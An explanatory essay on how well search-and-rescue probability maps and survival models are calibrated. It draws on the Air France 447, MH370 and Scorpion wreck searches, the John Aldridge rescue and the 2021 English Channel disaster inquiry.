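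Without a measured sweep width, land planners often have to rely on searchers' own estimates of their probability of detection (POD). *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) compared such estimates with what searchers had found. The Mountaineer Area Rescue Group (2012) plots the comparison in its training slides and calls the estimates "very subjective and often times unreliable". The group points out that the task is odd because searchers must judge their chance of finding something they did not see, in an area they only partly searched.

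An unreliable estimate can be too high or too low, but assuming good conditions makes the probability of detection (POD) too high. The International Maritime Organization's *IAMSAR Manual* (2019), the international guide to search and rescue, warns that conditions are seldom ideal. In its example, lookouts on a merchant ship searching for a 12-metre boat have a sweep width of 21.5 kilometres when visibility is 37 kilometres, but only 8.3 kilometres when visibility is 9 kilometres. If a planner uses the larger sweep width to plan a search with a coverage of 1, the exponential formula gives a POD of 63%. For the same search in the poorer visibility, the formula gives 32%.

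The manual provides corrections for weather, but lists other factors that are harder to measure, such as tired or poorly motivated lookouts. Experiments may miss some of these, because a volunteer who knows there are objects to find may look harder than a crew member on the third day of a search. On the other hand, a hidden dummy cannot shout or wave, so a measured POD may be too low for a lost person who can.

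### Lost people on land

Planners of wilderness searches have to predict how a lost person will behave, whereas planners of sea searches predict drift. dbS Productions' *Lost Person Behavior*, a handbook by the search researcher Robert Koester, describes how he and others built an international database because existing studies were too small or too local. The database groups past cases by type of person and region. Planners use its tables to draw rings around the person's last known position. For a hiker, the radius of the 50% ring is the distance within which half of the hikers in the database were found.

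The rings are drawn from the cases in the database, so they are calibrated for those cases. How well they fit the next missing hiker depends on how closely that hiker resembles the earlier ones. Sava, Twardy and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models*, note that standard, almost automatic first steps quickly resolve over 90% of searches. If 95 of 100 hikers are inside the 95% ring, and the 90 found quickly are all among them, then only five of the ten still missing are inside. The ring would then contain only 50% of the hikers for whom planners most need it.

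Sava and colleagues scored probability maps against past searches. The score depends on what share of the map was rated more probable than the place where searchers found the person, and it is 1 for a perfect map and about 0 for a random one. The distance rings scored 0.78 on 376 cases (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.82). At that score, someone who searched the cells from most to least probable would cover about 11% of the map, on average, before reaching the right one.

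The score indicates good discrimination, although adding empty land to the edges of the map would also raise it. The score does not measure calibration. Squaring every probability and rescaling the map would make its predictions far more confident, but the score would stay the same because the cells would keep the same order.

The project had a public website, MapScore, where researchers could test their own models on about 400 cases. Its operators suspended it because few people used it.

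Newer models simulate a lost person's movements. *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue Using An Agent-Based Approach* (2024) gives its simulated people four kinds of behaviour, including heading for water, and uses past cases to set how often each occurs. *Modeling Human Movement in the Wilderness* (2025), a doctoral dissertation from Virginia Tech, simulates people following trails, backtracking and staying put, and checks its model against real incidents. Unlike a plain ring, these models can account for a river or a road. They still depend on records of past searches, which are a biased sample.

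### Why past searches give poor feedback

Planners can check a probability map only against the objects that are found, and searchers are more likely to find objects in the areas the map marks as probable, because they search there more. Suppose planners mark an 80% zone in each of 100 cases, but only 60 of the objects are inside. Searchers concentrate on the zones and find 54 of those 60, but only 10 of the 40 objects outside. Of the 64 objects found, 54 (84%) were inside the zones, so the zones look slightly too large even though they were much too small.

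An analyst could correct for this by dividing each number of finds by its POD. In the example, 54/0.90 gives 60 objects inside and 10/0.25 gives 40 outside. But the correction works only if the PODs are right, and they are often among the least certain numbers in the records.

Chance discoveries are better evidence, because the map did not influence them. But if a fishing boat finds a raft a week later, an analyst has to work out where the raft was during the search. That usually requires a drift model, perhaps the one under test.

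Planners also change their inputs as reports come in. Scoring the last map before a discovery may give the software credit for a phone call that revealed where the person was. A fair test would score the first map, saved before anyone searched, separately from later ones. Many land cases never reach a common archive. According to Social Science Space, American search teams aren't required to file reports in any central place.

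### Judgement and the complete map

Testing the planner's own judgements, such as scenario weights and hazard intensities, would require records of what planners entered and which scenario proved true. Leaving out a possible scenario always makes the total weight given to the others too high, but other errors could make a scenario's weight too high or too low.

Lewis describes one informal test of the whole system. Once there was a working version of SAROPS, Allen used it to recreate the search for a sailboat that capsized in Chesapeake Bay in 2001, and it led to where the boat had been. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Allen already knew the boat's location.

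Complete maps need testing as well as the separate inputs, because errors can cancel or compound. Suppose a planner searches an area assigned a 95% probability of containing the target and expects a POD of 63%, for a POS of 60%. If the area's true probability is 85% and the true POD is 32%, as in the example of the merchant ship, the POS is only 27%. Such errors can also make the wrong plan look best. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives examples in which a search plan that is optimal by the planner's probabilities is not optimal by the true ones.

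## What did the searches for lost wrecks show about trusting the map?

Searches for sunken wrecks come closer than most rescues to providing the missing test of complete maps. Analysts often publish the map and their reasons for it, and if searchers find the wreck, anyone can compare its location with the map. The best-known cases involve a hydrogen bomb, a submarine and two airliners.

### Palomares and the Scorpion

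In January 1966 an American bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land and the fourth into the Mediterranean. Navy analysts turned several accounts of the fourth bomb's fall into a probability map and lowered the probability of each area as searchers covered it.

A local fisherman, Francisco Simó Orts, showed the Navy where he had seen a parachute carry something into the sea. Rear Admiral William Guest, who commanded the search at sea, made the waters around that spot one of his main search areas. In March the crew of the research submarine *Alvin* found the bomb there by following a track in the mud. The map mainly helped the Navy track how thoroughly it had searched, in case Guest had to report that nobody could find the bomb. The sighting could have sent searchers to the right area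 without any calculation.

The submarine USS *Scorpion* sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Underwater microphones had picked up sounds of the loss, and acoustics experts used the recordings to estimate a position southwest of the Azores. John Craven, a Navy scientist who had worked on the Palomares search, asked experts to rate the likelihood of various accounts of the submarine's last minutes. Analysts combined these scenarios into a map of the wreck's probable location. In October the research ship *Mizar* found the wreck a few hundred yards from the most probable cell.

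Stone and colleagues, who drew the map for the Air France search, count the *Scorpion* among the successes of their approach. The map was accurate, but the recordings had already narrowed the search from an ocean crossing to a small area, and the experts only had to refine the position within it. The Navy had also started searching before the map was ready. Nobody can say how much longer *Mizar* would have taken with the acoustic position alone.

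### The circle and the rectangle

Air France Flight 447 disappeared on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It had been sending its position by satellite every ten minutes. Its messages stopped about four minutes after the last position, so the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, concluded that it had hit the water within 40 nautical miles of that position. Stone and colleagues gave the area outside this circle zero probability of containing the wreck.

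The circle still covered about 17,000 square kilometres of water some 14,000 feet deep. Four searches failed before one succeeded, counting the days when aircraft and ships saw no debris.

| Search | Where | POD the analysts later assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships, 1–6 June 2009 | The surface | Varied by place, with a 70% chance that the whole search was ineffective |
| Listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June–July 2009 | Mainly along the planned flight path | 0.77 |
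| Sonar, August 2009 | An area south of the last known position | 0.90 |
| Sonar, April–May 2010 | A rectangle to the northwest, then areas to the south and west | 0.90 |

The BEA had asked a group of oceanographers to work out where the floating bodies and debris had started. They made several estimates of the currents and used each to trace the objects backward. They then dropped the paths they considered outliers, averaged the remaining crash positions, and drew the rectangle, which was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the wreck. With a probability of detection of 0.90, searching it should have had an 86% chance of success.

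Dropping outliers makes a region smaller, and averaging estimates can too. Suppose ten estimates each have a typical error of 30 nautical miles. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 9.5 miles. That rises to 27 miles if the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because all the estimates rely on the same few measurements. Measurements were scarce in this part of the Atlantic, and the currents near the equator are complex.

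One miss cannot refute a 95% estimate. Stone and colleagues' own backward drift calculation is better evidence against the rectangle. They started from the oceanographers' best estimate of the currents but added random errors to the currents and winds. The possible crash sites spread far beyond the 40-mile circle. Within the circle, the rectangle lay in a region of very low probability, according to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014).

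### How the analysts weighed the evidence

In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and colleagues to review everything and draw a new map. They combined three scenarios. The first, weighted 0.35, spread the probability evenly over the circle. The second, also weighted 0.35, used the nine earlier accidents in which airliners had lost control at cruising altitude. All nine had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began, so the analysts used a bell curve centred on the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 miles. The third, the backward drift calculation, was weighted 0.30 because the analysts had little confidence in the estimates of the currents.

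Data from past accidents helped a great deal. The wreck was about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, where the bell curve gives each square mile about nine times as much probability as the even spread does.

Stone and colleagues later decided that they should have multiplied the flight-based map by the drift evidence instead of mixing the two with scenario weights. Such weights suit rival accounts, only one of which can be true, but the drifting bodies were evidence about the crash site whether or not the pilots had lost control. Suppose the flight-based map gives 60% to area A and 40% to area B, and the positions of the bodies are three times as likely if the crash was in B. Multiplying gives B 67%. Converting the drift evidence into a map with 25% for A and 75% for B, then mixing it in with a weight of 0.30, gives B only 51%.

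The cruder method had the advantage of limiting the damage from a badly wrong drift map. Mixing in such a map with a weight of 0.30 can remove at most 30% of the probability that the flight evidence gives to the true location, while multiplying by the map could remove nearly all of it. With currents this uncertain, a planner might reasonably accept a less efficient calculation for that protection, though allowing for larger errors in the drift model would be better.

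The analysts were similarly cautious about the surface search. They used Coast Guard detection tables for a four-person raft, which is about the size of the aircraft galley that searchers eventually found. Based on those tables, it seemed unlikely that searchers would go almost six days without seeing debris. The analysts therefore assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know. With that assumption, a spot where the tables implied a 90% chance of detection kept 73% of its probability, before rescaling, instead of 10%.

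Their two accounts of this step do not match. In *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2011) describe combining two maps, with a 30% weight on the one that resulted from the surface search and 70% on the flight-based one. That would cut the drift scenario's share to roughly 9% before the underwater searches, while the method in their 2014 paper would leave it near 30%. Readers therefore cannot be sure how much the drift evidence counted, even though this is one of the best-documented search maps.

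### The beacons and the second map

Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that was supposed to emit a signal in water. Two ships towed listening equipment through the area for 31 days. The analysts estimated that the equipment had at least a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They used 90% because, in their experience, estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic.

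They also gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was

0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92.

If the impact would destroy either both beacons or neither, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The analysts gave this case a weight of 0.75 and the case where the beacons failed independently a weight of 0.25, and got a combined chance of 0.77. Every place within range of the ships therefore kept only 23% of its probability before rescaling.

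The analysts were not comfortable with the result. Their main map allowed for dead beacons, but they doubted that the beacons had survived, so they drew another map that assumed both had failed and left out the listening search.

In April 2011, after about a week of searching, underwater vehicles found the wreck in a high-probability area of the failed-beacon map. On the main map, the listening search had reduced the probability of that site by 77%. Relative to places the ships had not covered, the site was therefore more than four times as probable on the failed-beacon map as on the main one. The BEA later connected one of the recovered beacons to a fully charged battery and got no signal.

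Accounts differ on which map guided the search. Stone and colleagues write that the BEA used the main one. *Finding the Lost Flight*, by the analysts' employer, Metron, describes the new map as based on the possibility that both beacons had failed. The BEA planned to search every part of the circle that sonar had missed, beginning within 20 nautical miles of the last known position. Either map could have supported that plan, as could a list of the areas sonar had missed.

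Stone and colleagues concluded that one joint calculation of the wreck's location and the beacons' state would have been better than two maps. As a simplified example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the wreck is in waters the ships covered and a 20% chance that both beacons are dead. Otherwise both work, and the ships have a 90% chance of hearing them if the wreck is in the covered waters. After the listening search fails, a sonar search with a POD of 0.90 covers all the other waters and also fails.

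| Possibility | At the start | After the listening search | After the sonar search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck in covered waters, beacons dead | 12% | 21% | 58% |
| Wreck in covered waters, beacons working | 48% | 8% | 23% |
| Wreck elsewhere, beacons dead | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Wreck elsewhere, beacons working | 32% | 56% | 15% |

The chance that the beacons are dead rises from 20% to 35% and then to 62%, although nobody has examined a beacon. Each failed search elsewhere makes it more likely that the ships passed over the wreck without detecting a signal.

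The joint calculation would not by itself have changed the probabilities on the main map, which had already averaged over working and dead beacons in the same way. Adding the two rows for covered waters gives 81% in the last column, the same as an ordinary map with a POD of 0.72. If the analysts still distrusted the map, they must have thought the beacons were less likely to survive than their own inputs implied. They could have used the joint calculation to see how likely failure now was on those inputs, and then changed the 80% survival figure if they had a reason to.

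Damage to the recovered debris could justify a lower figure if the original estimate had left it out, but the map already included the results of the failed searches.

### Did the lack of a Bayesian map cost a year?

Stone and colleagues claim that not using a Bayesian approach to plan the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. They drew the map they credit with the success, and their company sells this kind of analysis, which is a reason to check the claim but not enough to dismiss it.

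A rough calculation lends it some support. If only the two flight-based scenarios are used, with equal weights, and the listening search is given a probability of detection (POD) of 0.77, the wreck site has the same probability per square mile as an uncovered spot 17 nautical miles from the last known position. A planner with those numbers in early 2010 would have searched the uncovered waters closer in, then the wreck site, then most of the outer circle. Relying too heavily on the beacons, as the main map did, would therefore not have ruled out the centre.

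But the people who produced those numbers already knew that the search of the rectangle had failed. In early 2010 the oceanographers' estimate was new and looked precise, and a Bayesian planner who gave it a high weight would have searched the same rectangle. In *Discussion*, a statistician's commentary on the Air France paper, Welsh (2014) argues that nobody can fairly redo the earlier searches with the benefit of hindsight, and that differences in information and beliefs may have mattered more than those in technique.

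In 2010 the BEA could already draw on Bayesian analysts. Stone and colleagues' 2011 paper reports that the BEA had contacted Metron in July 2009, before the first sonar search, and that the later work revised probability distributions from that year. Their 2014 paper leaves this out. The published papers do not show whether the BEA lost time by setting the 2009 work aside or whether that work was little help.

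Welsh also objected that a Bayesian calculation accounts only for the uncertainties that the analysts choose to include. For example, they used fixed values for the scenario weights and for the rate at which errors in the currents faded. Welsh credited the discovery to the analysts rather than to the method alone. If they had believed that the listening search ruled out the centre, the same formula would have kept searchers away from it.

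Stone agreed that the method needs careful use, but replied that the search required subjective judgements and that classical statistics offers no framework for combining them. Stone also pointed out that if the beacons had worked, the ships would very probably have heard them, and the BEA would then never have needed the analysts. On that account, the failed beacons caused most of the two-year delay. The overconfident rectangle may well have added months, but "up to one year" is an upper limit that nobody can test.

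### MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard. Radar last detected it near the northern tip of Sumatra, about six hours before its last exchange with a satellite. The roughly hourly satellite exchanges didn't include the aircraft's position, but their timing indicated its distance from the satellite, so each one placed it somewhere on a long arc across the Indian Ocean. Small shifts in radio frequency gave some information about its motion.

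*Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (Davey, Gordon and colleagues, 2016) describes how Australian defence scientists turned these data into a map. They simulated many flights from the last radar position, allowed each to change speed and direction, and gave more weight to those that fitted the satellite data. Accident investigators then supplied assumptions about how far the aircraft could have travelled after the last exchange.

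Unlike the Air France analysts, the scientists could test their method on flights whose paths they knew. They took six flights, four of them by the same aircraft, and kept only about as much satellite data as they had for MH370. They ran 60 tests, using ten selections of data from each flight. The aircraft's true position was inside the 85% region in all 60 tests, compared with about 51 expected from a calibrated method. Davey and colleagues concluded that their regions were slightly too large because they had allowed for more manoeuvres than airliners normally make.

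The sixty successes are limited evidence about the method's calibration because the ten tests on each flight are far from independent. A calibrated method would succeed on all sixty less than once in 10,000 times if the tests were independent, but 38% of the time if each of the six flights counts as a single test. The tests also covered only normal flights, so they could not check the assumptions about the final descent. Davey and colleagues warned that the search area might have to grow if those assumptions were wrong.

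The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) ran the underwater search for MH370 and changed the search area as the map changed. On the late-2015 map, the aircraft was ten times as likely to have crossed the last arc near 38° south as near 36° south. The bureau chose the rest of its search area to cover 85–90% of the probability along the arc. It also towed its sonar over a shipwreck it had come across to confirm that it could detect a scattered debris field. ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) reports that by November 2016 ships had searched nearly 120,000 square kilometres, covering more than 85% of the most probable flight paths with over 95% confidence of detection. They had found four shipwrecks but no aircraft.

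If the search area had a 0.85 probability of containing the wreck (POC) and the search had a 0.95 probability of detecting it there (POD), the search had an 81% chance of success. Even with a calibrated map, about one in five such searches would fail, so this failure does not show that the map was wrong. It should still reduce confidence in the map's assumptions.

New evidence then changed the map. The first piece of debris, which reached Réunion in 2015 after 508 days adrift, hardly changed the probabilities because it could have come from so many starting points. By 2017 searchers had more debris, better drift studies and satellite images of possible wreckage. A wing flap and the last satellite signals suggested a steep descent, which narrowed the area on either side of the arc. The ATSB identified less than 25,000 square kilometres as the most likely location and said the understanding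 of where the aircraft might be was "better now than it has ever been".

Searchers have not found the wreck in that area either. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched it in 2018 and continued north along the arc, covering more than 112,000 square kilometres in all. Gartland (2026), in *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6*, reports that the company has now mapped more than 140,000 square kilometres, including short searches in 2025 and January 2026. With the Australian search, the total is about 260,000 square kilometres, or 15 times the area of the Air France circle, though some of it may be counted twice.

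The search resumed on 6 December 2026 and is due to last 60 days, with interruptions. According to ABC News' *Malaysia resumes search for MH370 airliner missing for 12 years* (2026), Malaysia will pay Ocean Infinity $70 million only if it finds the wreck. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) puts the remaining area at 7,428.54 square kilometres. Malaysia's transport ministry describes the search area as the one with the highest probability of containing the aircraft, but that probability may still be low. Gartland lists several rival sites, some hundreds of kilometres farther north, and notes that some investigators doubt the satellite data altogether.

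### Why famous successes cannot show calibration

People remember the *Scorpion* and Air France 447 partly because searchers found the wrecks near where analysts had mapped them. Suppose analysts map 20 wrecks and mark a region on each map as 50% likely to contain the wreck, but only five wrecks are inside their regions. If searchers find those five and abandon the other 15, analysts will have five successes to write about, and readers will not see that the maps were badly overconfident. Search records are also biased because searchers find more objects in the places they search hardest.

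The BEA put the Air France analysts' study on its website on 20 January 2011, more than two months before the wreck was found, which makes their prediction better evidence than an account given afterwards. But the analysts had given the BEA two maps, so they had two chances to look right. A fair score would use a single map that combined the two in proportions fixed in advance, and even that score would cover only one search.

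Success also depends on how long people are willing to look. A wreck stays where it is, so investigators can spend months revising a map and send ships back year after year. The Air France analysts had about six months between receiving their assignment and publishing their study, while a coast guard planner has hours to find a swimmer who keeps moving.

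## What went right and wrong in searches for living people?

In July 2013 John Aldridge, a lobster fisherman, fell off his boat at night about 40 miles from Long Island. The U.S. Coast Guard rescued him after nearly 12 hours, although its first map was badly wrong and its software later froze. In November 2021 British rescuers probably searched the right part of the English Channel for people from a swamped inflatable boat. The rescuers did not find them and stopped looking while some were still alive.

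### The search for John Aldridge

According to a newspaper account, The Bulletin's *A speck in the sea* (2014), Aldridge's boat, the *Anna Mary*, was heading south on autopilot at six and a half knots while his two crewmates slept.

| Time on 24 July | Aldridge | The search |
|---|---|---|
| About 3:30 a.m. | Falls overboard and floats on air trapped in his upturned boots | Nobody knows he is missing |
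| 6:22 a.m. | Drifts, looking for a buoy to hold | His partner, Anthony Sosinski, calls the Coast Guard |
| Shortly before 8 a.m. | | A plane, a helicopter and a patrol boat get search patterns almost 30 miles too far north |
| 8:30 a.m. | | Planners enter a new theory of when he fell, and the map moves south |
| Later that morning | Reaches an anchored lobster buoy and holds on | Crews search for a drifting man |
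| Around midday | Cuts the buoy free, swims east and ties it to a second one | The *Anna Mary* passes within a quarter of a mile without seeing him |
| 2:19 p.m. | Waits on the rope between the two buoys | The helicopter finishes its third pattern, but SAROPS has frozen |
| 2:46 p.m. | | The helicopter starts along a line that an officer has picked out by hand |
| 2:58 p.m. | Waves at the helicopter | A pilot spots him |

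Sosinski had gone to bed at 9 p.m. and woken after 6 a.m., so Aldridge could have fallen at almost any point along the route. The possible search area was 1,800 square miles, far too much to cover. The planners narrowed it by assuming that Aldridge had fallen between 9:30 and 11:30 p.m., because he was supposed to wake Sosinski at 11:30 and had not done so. SAROPS then put the most likely positions about 15 miles offshore.

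The missed wake-up call was evidence, but the planners gave it too much weight. If every moment from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. had been equally likely, those two hours would have accounted for 22% of the probability. The missed call justified a higher figure, but not one close to 100%, because Aldridge sometimes let his partner sleep. Each hour of error moved the starting point six and a half nautical miles along the boat's route.

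Pete Winters, a civilian search controller, began to doubt the map. He radioed Sosinski, "fisherman to fisherman", and asked for help narrowing the area. Sosinski had by then found a broken handle on an ice chest and realised how Aldridge had fallen. Aldridge had been dragging the chests off a hatch so he could fill the lobster tanks with cold water before the boat reached its traps. The two men concluded that he had fallen somewhere between 25 and 40 miles offshore. Winters had sought new evidence about an input rather than overriding the map to fit his doubts, and the evidence came early enough that the searchers lost less than an hour to the first map.

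The second map was still based on the assumption that Aldridge was drifting. That was right for the first few hours, but not once he was holding a buoy anchored to the seabed. From then on, the simulated swimmers drifted away from him with the current. At half a knot, for example, they would have been two nautical miles away after four hours. From the water, Aldridge saw that the aircraft were flying their patterns at least a mile to the east, guessed that the Coast Guard thought he was still drifting, and swam towards the aircraft with the buoy.

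### How much credit does the software deserve?

SAROPS froze because the search had gone on so long and involved so many boats and aircraft. The command centre told the helicopter crew to go home. The crew objected, because they had about an hour before they would need to turn back for fuel, and once they landed, fatigue rules would ground them until the next day. Mark Averill, the command duty officer, then pointed to a line on the latest SAROPS map, and the crew found Aldridge 12 minutes after they started along it.

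*An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman*, published by Metron, which developed the program's mapping and search-planning components, says SAROPS "led the Coast Guard to the rescue". This is partly true, because Averill chose the line from a SAROPS map and would otherwise have had to estimate many hours of drift in his head. But Metron leaves out the wrong first map, the second conversation with Sosinski and the crash. People supplied the correction that moved the map to the right part of the ocean, and the line that succeeded did not come from the program's optimiser.

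The rescue doesn't show that Averill chose routes better than the optimiser, either. A fourth SAROPS pattern might have found Aldridge too. He had moved closer to the searchers since the earlier patterns, and two large buoys made him easier to see. To test the map, we would need to know how much probability it assigned to the place where the crew found him, and neither account includes that number.

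### How long can someone survive in the water?

Before drawing any map, the planners entered Aldridge's height and weight, the weather and the water temperature into a survival-time model, a program that estimates how long a person can last in the water. It estimated that he had at most 19 hours before hypothermia overcame him and his muscles failed. The team treated this as a best case, because very few people last more than three or four hours in the North Atlantic.

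The gap between four and 19 hours exists partly because cold water can kill in several ways. In water below about 15°C, the shock of immersion can make people gasp and drown within two minutes. Over the next 15 minutes their hands, arms and legs weaken, and anyone without a good lifejacket may be unable to keep their head up. Hypothermia usually takes at least half an hour. A model of how fast the body cools can be accurate about hypothermia and still overestimate survival, because many people drown first.

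The water around Aldridge was warmer, at 22°C, so his main problem was staying afloat. The boots helped him float, but nobody ashore could have entered them in the model.

Estimates in hours are also hard to compare. The *IAMSAR Manual* gives a realistic upper limit of about 20 hours for someone in ordinary clothes in water at 13°C. That is longer than the limit estimated for Aldridge, even though his water was nine degrees warmer, probably because his estimate was for how long he could stay afloat and the manual's is for survival. An operator who sees only the number of hours might not notice this difference.

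Survival time also has to be counted from the right moment. The planners first assumed that Aldridge fell between 9:30 and 11:30 p.m., which would have put the end of his 19 hours between 4:30 and 6:30 the next afternoon. Counted from his actual fall, the 19 hours ended at 10:30 p.m. The mistake that sent aircraft to the wrong place could also have ended the search several hours too soon.

These models are difficult to test. Experimenters must take volunteers out of the water long before they are in danger, so researchers depend on accident records, which usually give only a minimum or maximum survival time. Aldridge's rescue shows that he could survive for at least eleven and a half hours, but not how much longer he could have lasted. A body found after ten hours shows only that the person died sometime before then. The records can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because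 if coordinators stop searching when the model's predicted survival time runs out, they will rarely find anyone who lived longer.

The U.S. Coast Guard is leading a project on a Probability of Survival Decision Aid. The project is collecting details of real immersions from several countries, including people's age, build, swimming ability and flotation. The Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026), a British government response, says the project aims to gather enough data to decide whether the international guidance needs updating. Meanwhile, HM Coastguard, the British service, is keeping its present model because the model follows that guidance. This makes the model consistent with other countries' practice, but it isn't evidence that the predicted times are right.

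### When should a search stop?

A witness at the Cranston Inquiry (2025), the public inquiry into the Channel disaster, cited the international rule. The coordinator remains in charge until a rescue, or until it is apparent that "further efforts would be of no avail". The rule gives no number. A rough calculation of what another search could achieve is

chance of a rescue = chance that the person is alive × POC × POD.

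If there is a 10% chance that someone is alive, a 50% chance that they are in the next search area and a 60% chance that searchers would spot them there, the chance of a rescue is 3%. Whether that is enough to justify the search depends on the danger to the crew and on who else needs the aircraft. To calculate it, the coordinator needs the probability that the person is alive, which a survival model doesn't supply if it gives only a maximum survival time. "Nineteen hours at most" is compatible with either a 5% or a 60% chance of being alive after 12 hours.

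When to stop searching may also depend on which scenario is true. In May 2014 the yacht *Cheeki Rafiki* lost its keel and capsized in the Atlantic, more than 700 miles from Nova Scotia, with four men aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard suspended its search after two days, then resumed it two days later following appeals from the men's families and the British government. Searchers later found the upturned hull with the life raft still stowed, but they never found the men.

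After two days in the cold Atlantic, men in the water would almost certainly have been dead, but men in a raft might not have been. Suppose that, at the outset, there was a 30% chance that the crew had reached the raft, and that the search had an 80% chance of spotting a raft but only a 20% chance of spotting swimmers. When the search failed, the chance that they were in the raft would have fallen to about 10%:

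(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.097.

With four lives at stake, a 10% chance could justify more flights. These figures are invented, but they show why the decision to resume the search should have depended on evidence about whether the men were alive. Information about the raft was such evidence, but public pressure was not. Finding the raft still in its place removed the main reason to continue searching.

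Aircraft that must fly hundreds of miles also have less time to search. Practical Boat Owner's *Official report into the Cheeki Rafiki tragedy* quotes a warning that sailors on long offshore passages cannot rely on rescue services as they can elsewhere.

### The Channel disaster

On the evening of 23 November 2021, an inflatable boat left France for England with at least 33 people aboard. Two survived. The Cranston Inquiry (2026) identified most of the 27 people whose bodies were recovered and concluded that four more were missing.

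The search coordinator at Dover took a call from the boat at 01:48 and thought the emergency was real. At 02:27 HM Coastguard, which called the incident Charlie, broadcast a Mayday relay, which required ships in the area to respond. The *Flamant*, a French warship about 15 minutes away, did not respond. The *Valiant*, a British Border Force cutter, reached the broadcast position at 03:24, within minutes of the boat being swamped. A rescue helicopter, R163, joined the search at 04:03.

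The two crews found three small boats between them, and the *Valiant* took everyone off. None of the boats matched what HM Coastguard knew about Charlie, but the coordinator decided that the second one was Charlie. By the end of the night shift, everyone involved believed that Charlie's passengers were safe.

The inquiry traced this partly to a widespread belief among coastguard staff that callers from small boats exaggerated their distress. The belief came from experience. HM Coastguard's *Small Boat Review*, an internal draft, describes callers often reporting people dying or in the water when rescuers then found much less danger. But this experience was a biased sample, because rescuers can check a call against the state of the boat only if they find it, and a boat that has sunk is harder to find.

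Even if most callers did exaggerate, that would not have justified closing the case. If 19 out of 20 such calls were exaggerated, there would still be a 5% chance that more than 30 people were drowning.

The calls had stopped, and neither crew had found a sinking boat. Both observations would be expected whether the callers had exaggerated and been picked up by the *Valiant* or the boat had sunk and soaked the phones, yet they seemed to confirm that Charlie was safe. Suppose the coordinator had thought there was an 80% chance that Charlie's passengers were aboard the *Valiant* and a 20% chance that they were in the sea. If silence was equally likely in both cases, those probabilities should not have changed, however long the silence lasted. The inquiry found that the coordinator gave no serious thought to the possibility that the passengers were in the sea.

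HM Coastguard says the conclusion was appropriate given what the coordinator knew. Its reasons include the end of the calls and the similarity between the number of people rescued and the number in an early French report. The inquiry's view is more convincing, because it found an obvious conflict between the second boat and the information about Charlie. Staff also had better checks available, such as matching phone numbers, which they had used that night to identify duplicate reports of other boats. They called Charlie on WhatsApp at 04:15, but the call failed. The failed call was weak evidence for the worse explanation, since people aboard the *Valiant* might have had a working phone.

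French police later told HM Coastguard that people on a passing small boat had reported seeing others in the water. The French coastguard had not passed this on. The witnesses were on the third boat that the *Valiant* reached. The *Valiant* arrived there at 06:46 and, according to the inquiry, ended its search at that time.

The mistake was harder to catch because the records listed the first boat as Charlie, while the coordinator believed Charlie was the second and had not written this down. The coordinator was the only fully qualified member of the search team at Dover and had no break in a 12-hour shift. A more senior officer should have reviewed the decisions but did not. The day shift then relied on the handover and the faulty records. Staff closed the incident at 15:21, more than two hours after HM Coastguard learned that a fishing boat had found bodies, and noted that 41 people had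 been recovered.

Nobody searched for Charlie's passengers between 06:46 and 12:57. Michael Tipton, the inquiry's expert on survival, concluded that most were probably still alive when the *Valiant* arrived at 03:24, and that some probably lived until about 07:00 and a smaller number until the early afternoon. Issa Mohamed Omar, a survivor, remembered about ten people being alive in the morning. The National's *Failures, mistakes and staffing cuts that led to deadliest English Channel crossing* (2026) reports that one victim was believed to have died half an hour before rescue.

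These times are uncertain, partly because Tipton had no French post-mortem results. The inquiry's summary also gives two estimates for the four missing people that are hard to reconcile: they probably survived no more than four or five hours in the water, yet may have died as late as 12:30, about nine hours after the boat was swamped. Whatever the exact times, the search should have lasted at least through 24 November by HM Coastguard's own calculation of the upper limit for survival. The inquiry concluded that an adequate search that day would have saved more lives.

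### Why the later drift calculations do not vindicate the search

HM Coastguard had drift software, SARIS, but the evidence suggests that nobody used it to plan the search that night. The inquiry found that R163 had no formal search planning. According to HM Coastguard, the coordinator set the search area from experience. It was first a rectangle between navigation marks, covering the route small boats usually took, and then the area around a lightvessel after the *Valiant* reported boats there. Someone could have run SARIS without it affecting the plan, but these findings make that unlikely.

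The reviewers made the SARIS plans in the internal review afterwards. They simulated a person in the water, pushed by the wind at 0.011 times its speed plus 0.07 knots, so a 10-knot wind would add 0.18 knots to the drift. They allowed half a nautical mile for error in the starting position and 30% for error in the drift. They calculated where the person would have been when R163 arrived and at 05:00, using both the program's stored wind data and measurements from the night. They also ran the drift backwards from where the fishing boat found the bodies. In every case, the calculated drift during R163's search lay inside the area R163 covered.

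The agreement among so many runs is weaker evidence than it appears, because most used the same tidal data and all the forward runs made the same allowances for error. A mistake in either could have affected many runs at once. The half-mile allowance was a guess, because there was no guidance on the accuracy of WhatsApp positions. The inquiry still accepted, from separate drift studies, that R163 had probably covered the right area.

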